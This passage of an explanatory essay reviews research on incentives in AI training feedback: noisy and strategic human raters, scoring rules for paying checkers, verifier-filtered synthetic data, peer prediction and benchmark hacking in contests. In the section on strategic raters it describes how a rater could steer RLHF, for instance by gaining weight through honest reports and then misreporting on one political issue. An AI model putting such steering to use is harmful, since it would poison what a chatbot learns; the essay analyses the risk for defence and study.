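The error can point in any direction and depend on everything that has happened so far, but its size in round t is at most C·t^(ρ−1), where C is a constant and ρ is between 0 and 1. If C is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000. If ρ is 1, the error never has to shrink. Cheng and her co-authors base the assumption that the error shrinks on behavioural studies in which people's feedback improved as they used a system and discovered their own tastes. They think treating an ordinary user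 as an adversary is too pessimistic.

Surprisingly, the assumption may not make learning any easier. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d·max{√T, T^ρ}, where d is the number of song features, even if it knows ρ. Other researchers had found the same order for errors that have the same total size but don't have to shrink. Because those researchers studied slightly different settings, the paper says only that its result "hints" that the assumption doesn't help.

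| ρ | Largest error allowed in round 10,000 | Average regret per round, T = 10,000 | Average regret per round, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table sets C and d to 1 and ignores other constants, so only the pattern matters. When ρ is above 0.5, average regret falls at the same rate as the user's largest possible error, so the app improves no faster than the user. When ρ is below 0.5, the ordinary randomness of people's choices slows learning, and the user's errors don't change the order of the regret.

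The proof shows how small errors can hide what someone wants. Suppose ρ is 0.75 and there are 10,000 rounds, so an error of 0.1 is always allowed. Energy is measured relative to the average song, and a user's ideal level θ is equally likely to be 0.316 or −0.316. A song with energy a is worth θa − a²/2 to the user, and the app can choose any a between −0.316 and 0.316. If the user misjudges each song by −θa, the song seems to be worth −a²/2 to either type of user, and the error never exceeds 0.316², or 0.1. Both types then appear to like average songs best. The app can do no better than play those, and it loses 0.05 a round, or 500 in total. The paper proves the bound first for users who rate songs directly, then extends it to comparisons. An honest person's errors are unlikely to follow this exact pattern, so real users may be easier to learn from than the bound suggests.

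The algorithm, RoSMID, keeps a guess at the best song. In each round it compares this guess with a random song nearby and uses the answer to move the guess slightly in the direction the user seems to favour. The step size is proportional to 1/(d·T^max{0.5, ρ}), apart from a logarithmic factor, so over 10,000 rounds the steps are ten times smaller for ρ = 0.75 than for ρ = 0.5. Small steps stop a run of bad answers from moving the guess too far, but they also slow its progress. RoSMID's regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. To prove this, the researchers use the fact that misleading answers do less damage when the guess is already close to the best song. A bound on regret therefore gives a tighter bound on that damage, which gives a tighter bound on regret, and they repeat the argument until the bounds stop improving.

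RoSMID's guarantee holds only if there is a single best song and the user's enjoyment falls more and more steeply with distance from it. The guarantee also requires a known ρ. If ρ is unknown, the choice of step size involves a tradeoff between low regret and tolerance for errors. One step size tolerates any errors whose total grows more slowly than T^0.75, and its regret over T = 10,000 rounds is of order 100 when there are no errors. Another tolerates totals up to nearly T^0.9, but its error-free regret is of order 1,600.

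The experiments used simulated users with five-dimensional tastes over 100,000 rounds. For every tested ρ below 1, regret grew more slowly than T^ρ, as the theorem predicts. When the algorithms weren't given ρ, RoSMID did best, although Sparring, an older method without a guarantee, performed about as well.

This model describes error, not deliberate strategy, and is much simpler than RLHF, which has to combine many raters' judgments on a huge variety of prompts. A chatbot developer can't use the theorem to work out how many comparisons to buy. It does suggest that buying more may help only as fast as raters improve, and raters may not improve. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that prolonged psychological strain could shift raters' preferences in a consistent direction, and that averaging over more raters wouldn't remove the shift. The paper proposes an audit for this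 effect but hasn't measured it. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, a lasting shift would mean ρ = 1, which would make the guarantee worthless.

### Raters who misreport on purpose

Practice may not reduce deliberate distortion. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, so experience could increase distortion. But deliberate errors, unlike honest ones, respond to incentives, and the developer can change what annotators gain by lying.

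Raters can lie by exaggerating their preferences. A rater who would honestly choose one kind of answer 60% of the time can choose it every time to make a slight preference look strong. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a 2026 proof by Kleine Buening and others that raters can steer RLHF by manipulating their choice probabilities in this way. It adds that this is no longer possible in the limit where everyone always picks the answer they prefer, because nobody can then overstate how much they prefer it.

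*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies raters who want influence. Each rater reports the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and later learns which answer was really preferred. With equal weights, regret relative to the best rater can grow linearly over time, because even a perfect rater gets only an equal share of the vote. Hao and Duan instead multiply each rater's weight after every round by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α is a small constant.

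The choice of squared error matters because some other rules reward workers for misreporting their beliefs. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example of a rule that assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the truth (which is 0 or 1), 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting 0.6 but 0.6 for reporting 0.8. Under squared error, the same worker expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.28 for 0.8 and 0.40 for 1, so honesty is best. Even a small change to the formula can remove this incentive to be honest. Hedge, a standard method that multiplies weights by e^(−η × error), where η is a learning rate, encourages confident workers to exaggerate.

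With N raters and T rounds, the honest rule's regret is at most 3√(T ln N/2). For five raters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 269, or 0.027 per round. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could consult only one worker per round, it needed 2,500 rounds to reach the point where it chose the best worker nearly 80% of the time.

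The rule works only if the truth eventually becomes known. The 2024 paper assumes that customers' experience will reveal it. The 2026 paper instead focuses on questions that sensors can settle later, such as whether a road is congested, and notes that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. If the check is wrong with probability up to ε, the bound on average regret rises by 2ε, and running the process longer does not remove this increase. Sensors cannot settle many of the judgments that chatbot developers need, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder.

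The raters in this model also care only about their own weight, so the theorem doesn't rule out manipulation by raters with other goals. Someone who wanted to tilt a chatbot's answers on one political issue could build up a high weight by reporting honestly on everything else, then misreport on that issue.

### Checking synthetic data

Developers also train models on data generated by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Repeating this can make a model steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from only 200,000 examples. Checking the synthetic examples improved the results. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues, including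 Xu, ask how much an imperfect checker can help.

In their procedure, a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, the model retrains on what remains, and the cycle repeats. The verifier may be a person or a better model. The theory covers linear regression, in which the model estimates coefficients θ* from data of the form y = x·θ* + noise. The verifier uses its own version of the coefficients, θc, and accepts a data point if y is close enough to x·θc. Its bias is the distance between θc and θ*.

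For example, suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0, the verifier uses a slope of 2.1, and a model trained on a few real points estimates 2.6. The verifier mostly rejects points that are too high, so retraining on the rest lowers the estimate. This continues until the estimate reaches 2.1, where the verifier rejects as many points above the line as below it. The error has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1, but it won't fall further. If the real data had given an estimate of 2.03, the same process would have raised the error from 0.03 to 0.1.

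Yi and colleagues prove both parts of this pattern. In a single round, filtering reduces the random error in the estimate but can add the verifier's bias, so it helps most when the original model is poor and the verifier is nearly right. In the long run, the estimate converges to θc, and a stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the limit.

They also tested the procedure on an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits were sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly. The generator was given no more real images, so the extra information had to come from the verifier. Experiments with a small language model that summarised news articles also fitted the theory.

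*Spend Wisely* (2025) found a similar rise and fall in performance when a reward model filtered the synthetic data and each round used the same amount of it. Increasing the amount each round usually helped, but some of those runs also declined after very long training.

The verifier in this theory always reports what it believes. A hired checker who is merely lenient would, within limits, only slow the process, but one with a consistent bias, like the rater who always picks the longer answer, would change the resulting model.

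## Paying for effort and honest reports

A worker hired to check data can lie about what they found or not check at all. Suppose a company pays a worker to judge whether an answer in its training data is correct. Before checking, the worker thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. Checking takes effort that the worker would need 0.10 to make up for, and it moves their belief to either 90% or 10%. The company later learns the truth, so it can base the payment on both the worker's report r and the outcome x, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't.

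One option is the quadratic rule, which pays a[1 − (x − r)²]. A worker who honestly reports a belief p earns a[1 − p(1 − p)] on average. That is 0.75a when p is 50% and 0.91a when p is 90% or 10%, so checking raises expected pay by 0.16a. This increase covers the cost of checking once a reaches 0.625, at which point the company pays 0.569 per answer on average.

The company could instead pay 0.25 whenever the answer the worker calls likelier is right. A worker who guesses then earns 0.125 on average, and one who checks earns 0.225. The difference is exactly the cost of checking, so this rule also gets the worker to check, for 40% of the price. No rule can get the worker to check for less unless the worker sometimes has to pay the company.

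Both are proper scoring rules, meaning payments for a forecast under which reporting one's true belief maximises expected pay, so the company can't choose between them on honesty alone. The quadratic rule is expensive because it pays 0.469 to someone who reports 50% without checking. The company could subtract 0.469 from every payment without changing anyone's incentives, but a worker who checked and was unlucky would then owe it 0.35. The drawback of the cheaper rule is that a worker who is 90% sure earns just as much by reporting 60%, so the company learns only which answer the worker thinks is more likely.

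### Learning what to pay

The company could work out these payments because it knew what checking costs and how much it reveals. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023), by Siyu Chen, Jibang Wu, Yifan Wu and Zhuoran Yang, studies a company that knows neither. Jibang Wu was Xu's student, but Xu is not an author.

In each round, the company announces a payment rule, and the worker picks one of K effort levels, sees some evidence and reports a belief. The company uses the report to make a decision, then learns the truth and pays the worker. Chen and colleagues prove that the company can limit its search to proper rules. If another rule leads the worker to lie, some proper rule pays the worker as much for reporting the true belief as the best lie would have earned. The company can then treat reports as honest and use them to learn how informative each effort level is.

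The algorithm learns costs by finding the payment at which the worker changes their behaviour. If the worker starts checking when the bonus for a right answer reaches 0.25, and checking raises the chance of being right by 40 percentage points, then checking must cost the worker 0.10. The algorithm treats each effort level as an option in a bandit problem. The reward for an option is the most profit the company can make while getting the worker to choose that level. Like UCB, the algorithm picks the level with the highest plausible profit.

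Because of this optimism, the algorithm may choose a rule that looks slightly more profitable than it is and pays too little to get the worker to check. The algorithm therefore mixes in a rule that is already known to work. Suppose it estimates that a bonus of 0.24 is enough, and 0.50 is known to be enough. With two effort levels, the known rule gets a weight of 20% in round 1,000, so the company offers 0.292 and the worker checks. By round 1,000,000 the weight is 2%, so the estimate has to be correspondingly more accurate.

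Regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is about 0.05 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 a round over a million. Regret doesn't depend on the number of possible truths, so forecasting a company's exact sales is no harder in this respect than answering a yes/no question. Nobody has shown whether T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for this problem.

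The result assumes, among other things, that the company starts with one payment rule that induces each effort level. Otherwise, the set of rules that induce the best level may be so small that the algorithm never finds one, and regret can be linear. The company must also see which effort level the worker chose, even though the payment can't depend on it. This combination is slightly odd, because a company that could base payment on effort would just pay 0.10 for the level it wants.

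The theorem also assumes that the worker is short-sighted and maximises only the current round's pay. A worker who looked further ahead could use the deceptive buyer's trick and refuse to check for less than 0.50. The company would then conclude that checking costs 0.20, and the worker would earn 0.45 per answer instead of 0.225.

Later work has sped up learning but kept most of this structure. Wang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, focus more on finding one good rule than on limiting losses along the way. Their algorithm gets within ε of the best profit in a number of rounds of order 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ in the earlier analysis. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 rounds instead of a million, ignoring constants. They still assume that the principal sees the agent's effort, and suggest making this possible by, for example, hosting an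 online survey on the principal's own website or placing trusted employees among street interviewers.

### Workers who dislike risk

All of this assumes that workers care only about their average pay. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example in which people who also dislike uncertainty no longer report honestly under the quadratic rule. An analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success can report 75% and receive 93.75 if it succeeds or 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst reports 50%, and the investor wrongly concludes that the analyst knows nothing.

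Liu and Saona show which payment rules for yes/no questions give people in their model no reason to misreport, however risk-averse they are. Apart from some freedom in what to pay people who claim certainty, such a rule must either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount when the answer reported as likelier is right and a lower fixed amount when it is wrong. The 0.25 bonus has this form. This gives an employer who doesn't know how risk-averse its workers are another reason to choose the bonus, but the employer won't learn their exact probabilities.

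The bonus also relies on both answers being equally likely at the start. If the correct answer is "harmless" 90% of the time, a moderator can be right that often without checking anything. Checking then adds little to their pay if it usually leaves "harmless" as the likelier answer. For a worker with a known level of risk aversion, the strongest incentive to check comes from a payment rule that makes the worker's best answer switch at the prior belief. For a risk-neutral worker, this could mean paying nine times as much for a correct "harmful" as for a correct "harmless", so that an uninformed guess earns the same on average either way.

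### When there is no truth to pay on

Preference labels fit these models badly. Often no later event shows which of two chatbot answers was better, so a scoring rule has nothing to compare the report with.

The usual substitute is another rater. Suppose two raters each get a bonus when they agree, and each would be right 90% of the time after checking. If both check independently, they agree 82% of the time, while a rater who guesses agrees with a careful one only half the time. A bonus of 0.3125 is therefore just enough to cover the 0.10 cost of checking. But if both raters always pick the longer answer, they always agree and each earns 0.3125 without checking, compared with 0.156 after costs when both check.

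Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, study more careful schemes that score how a rater's reports correlate with those of others. These scores can remove the reward for always choosing the first answer, but two raters who both always choose the longer one still correlate perfectly. The researchers address a separate weakness. Under most of these schemes, honesty maximizes a rater's average score, but it may not be best if the employer turns scores into pay through, say, a bonus for the top tenth, or if raters dislike risk. None of the existing schemes they examined naturally avoids this without strong assumptions. Turning each score into a lottery for a fixed prize solves the problem, but often makes pay less sensitive to the quality of the work.

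Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model annotators who choose both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They keep the assumptions developers already make when fitting reward models to comparisons. They propose a payment scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, that they "hope to prove" rewards effort, makes honesty an equilibrium and prevents uninformed reporting from being one. So the theory of payment is much less complete for the kind of feedback chatbot developers use most than it is for forecasts.

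### Paying for results

Xu's own work on this subject deals with moral hazard, which arises when a principal can't base payment on an agent's action and has to pay for results instead. Suppose a careful video costs its creator 0.20 to make and has a 60% chance of becoming popular, while a quick one costs nothing and has a 20% chance. If a platform could pay for care directly, 0.20 would be enough. If it can pay only for popularity, the bonus must be 0.50, because care raises the chance of earning it by only 40 percentage points. The platform then pays 0.30 on average, which leaves the creator an average profit of 0.10.

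*Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Xu co-authored, extends this to a sequence of steps. At each step the agent chooses an action that affects the next state, and the payment depends on the current state and the next one. For a video platform, the state might be the size of a creator's audience.

The agent looks ahead, so profits at later steps change what the platform has to pay now. Suppose a popular video brings a large audience, without which the creator can't expect a profit of 0.10 next month. Popularity is then worth the bonus plus 0.10 to the creator, so a bonus of 0.40 is enough today. If the platform instead planned to support struggling creators, so that only those whose videos had failed got the 0.10, today's bonus would have to rise to 0.60. Wu and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all the costs and probabilities can find the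 best contracts quickly by working backwards from the last step.

A platform that has to learn them faces the following regret rates:

| Payment depends on | Agent looks ahead | Platform knows agent's costs | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action itself | No | No | √T |
| The result | No | No | T^(2/3) |
| The result | No | Yes | √T |
| The result | Yes | Yes | √T |

Knowing the agent's costs improves the rate because it makes switching points more informative. If the creator switches to careful videos at a bonus of 0.50, care might cost 0.20 and raise the chance of popularity by 40 points, or cost 0.10 and raise it by 20 points. A platform that knows the cost is 0.20 can immediately work out that the increase is 40 points. Without knowing the cost, it has to pay for many videos of both kinds, including the quick ones it doesn't want, and count how many become popular.

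The better rate requires the platform to know creators' costs. Platforms rarely do, and a creator who is asked about them has a reason to exaggerate. Each action must also make some set of results more likely, by a fixed margin, than any other action does. In the multi-step problem, the theorem covers two methods. One makes good use of data but may take too long to compute, while the other is fast but has a regret bound with a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers leave open whether a single method can avoid both problems.

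"Far-sighted" has a limited meaning here as well. The creator plans ahead within one contract but doesn't try to influence the contracts the platform will offer later. Wu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that one person on a huge platform barely affects what its algorithm learns. That is plausible for a small creator, but less so for an agency that represents thousands of creators.

### Working for the score

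Even when a platform can measure results, the measure may reward the wrong kind of work. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, study competitions in which people build models and the highest-scoring models win prizes. They released the paper in April 2026 and broadened it in a September revision to cover "performance manipulation" in areas such as software contracts and research grants.

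Contestants divide their time between two types of effort. Creative effort produces ideas that could be useful beyond the contest, and it pays off more for more able people. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings for a standard model, raises a contestant's score equally whatever their ability and has no lasting value to the host. The host sees only the score. Qiu and her co-authors compare how each contestant works in the contest with how they would work without prizes, when they would still care somewhat about doing well. A contestant is manipulating if the contest leads them to do more mechanistic work but no more creative work.

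They prove that the least able contestants do this, while more able contestants who would do some of each without prizes do more of both when there are prizes. Suppose a contestant's first hour on an original idea would add 0.1 points to their score, while the first hour of tuning adds 1 point and each later hour adds less than the one before. Without a prize, they tune until another hour would add only 0.3 points. With a small prize, they tune until another hour would add 0.15, which is still more than the 0.1 they would gain from working on the idea. With a larger prize, they tune until another hour would add less than 0.1, and then start to work on original ideas.

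Steeper prizes therefore help in the model by shrinking the group that manipulates, although those who remain in it tune even more than before. Prizes are "steeper" if the gap between every pair of neighbouring ranks is at least as large as before. Doubling every prize makes prizes steeper, as does removing the prize for last place. Replacing prizes of 6, 4 and 0 with 10, 0 and 0 doesn't, because the gap between second and third disappears, so the theorem doesn't support giving all the money to the winner.

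Qiu and colleagues' evidence comes from 28 contests held from 2010 to 2021 on Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions. They had language models label the techniques in nearly 1,500 of the contestants' public scripts. Taking the logarithm of a variable counted as mechanistic, for example, while extracting titles such as "Doctor" from passengers' names to estimate their age and status counted as creative. A stronger model rechecked each "creative" label and confirmed 63.2% of them. The researchers used the stronger model's label where the two differed, but that is a lot of disagreement about the distinction the study depends on.

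The paper gives two figures for how much more creative the experts were. In the raw averages, experts used 1.87 creative techniques per script and others used 0.85, so "twice" as many is about right. Part of this gap comes from differences between contests. Within the same contest, experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than others, on a base of about 0.9, which is the "almost 50%" in the conclusion. The second figure is better for the theory, but it is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 10% to 80%. Experts used no more mechanistic techniques than others in the same contest.

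These results fit the model, but they don't test its main claim. Testing it would require comparing the same people with and without prizes, or contests with steeper and flatter prizes. The measure of expertise is also a problem, because Kaggle bases its coding ranks on votes for the code people share. If original code attracts votes, experts will look more creative almost by definition.

The revised paper also predicts that once AI makes mechanistic work productive enough, everybody will rely on it, and scores will no longer reveal ability or help an employer choose between candidates. The Kaggle data can't test this prediction because they end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. As a remedy, the paper proposes setting tasks that depend more on creative work, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar system.

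The remedy assumes that AI helps only with the mechanistic part. This no longer looks right, because AI has reportedly helped produce a new algorithm, which is creative work by the contest paper's definition. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. The problem had been open for decades. According to Aaronson, the three credited the main ideas to an AI model, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

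If AI gives everyone the same creative ability, harder tasks won't bring back the differences between candidates. If it helps experts more, because they choose better problems and spot wrong answers, scores may still distinguish them. The model could represent either case if AI also affected the creative side, and steeper prizes might then have different effects.

### Why platforms hold back

Many people who give feedback have no contract that a developer could redesign. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers ordinary chatbot users instead of the contracted professionals usually assumed, and proposes filtering the users' ratings rather than paying for better ones. The system shows users answers from both a stronger and a weaker model, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the stronger model's answers.

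Where contracts do exist, a platform trying to learn the best one would have to keep changing what people earn and sometimes pay for work it expects to be poor. These difficulties add to the obstacles Wu named, which are the cost of rebuilding existing systems and weak pressure from competitors and regulators.
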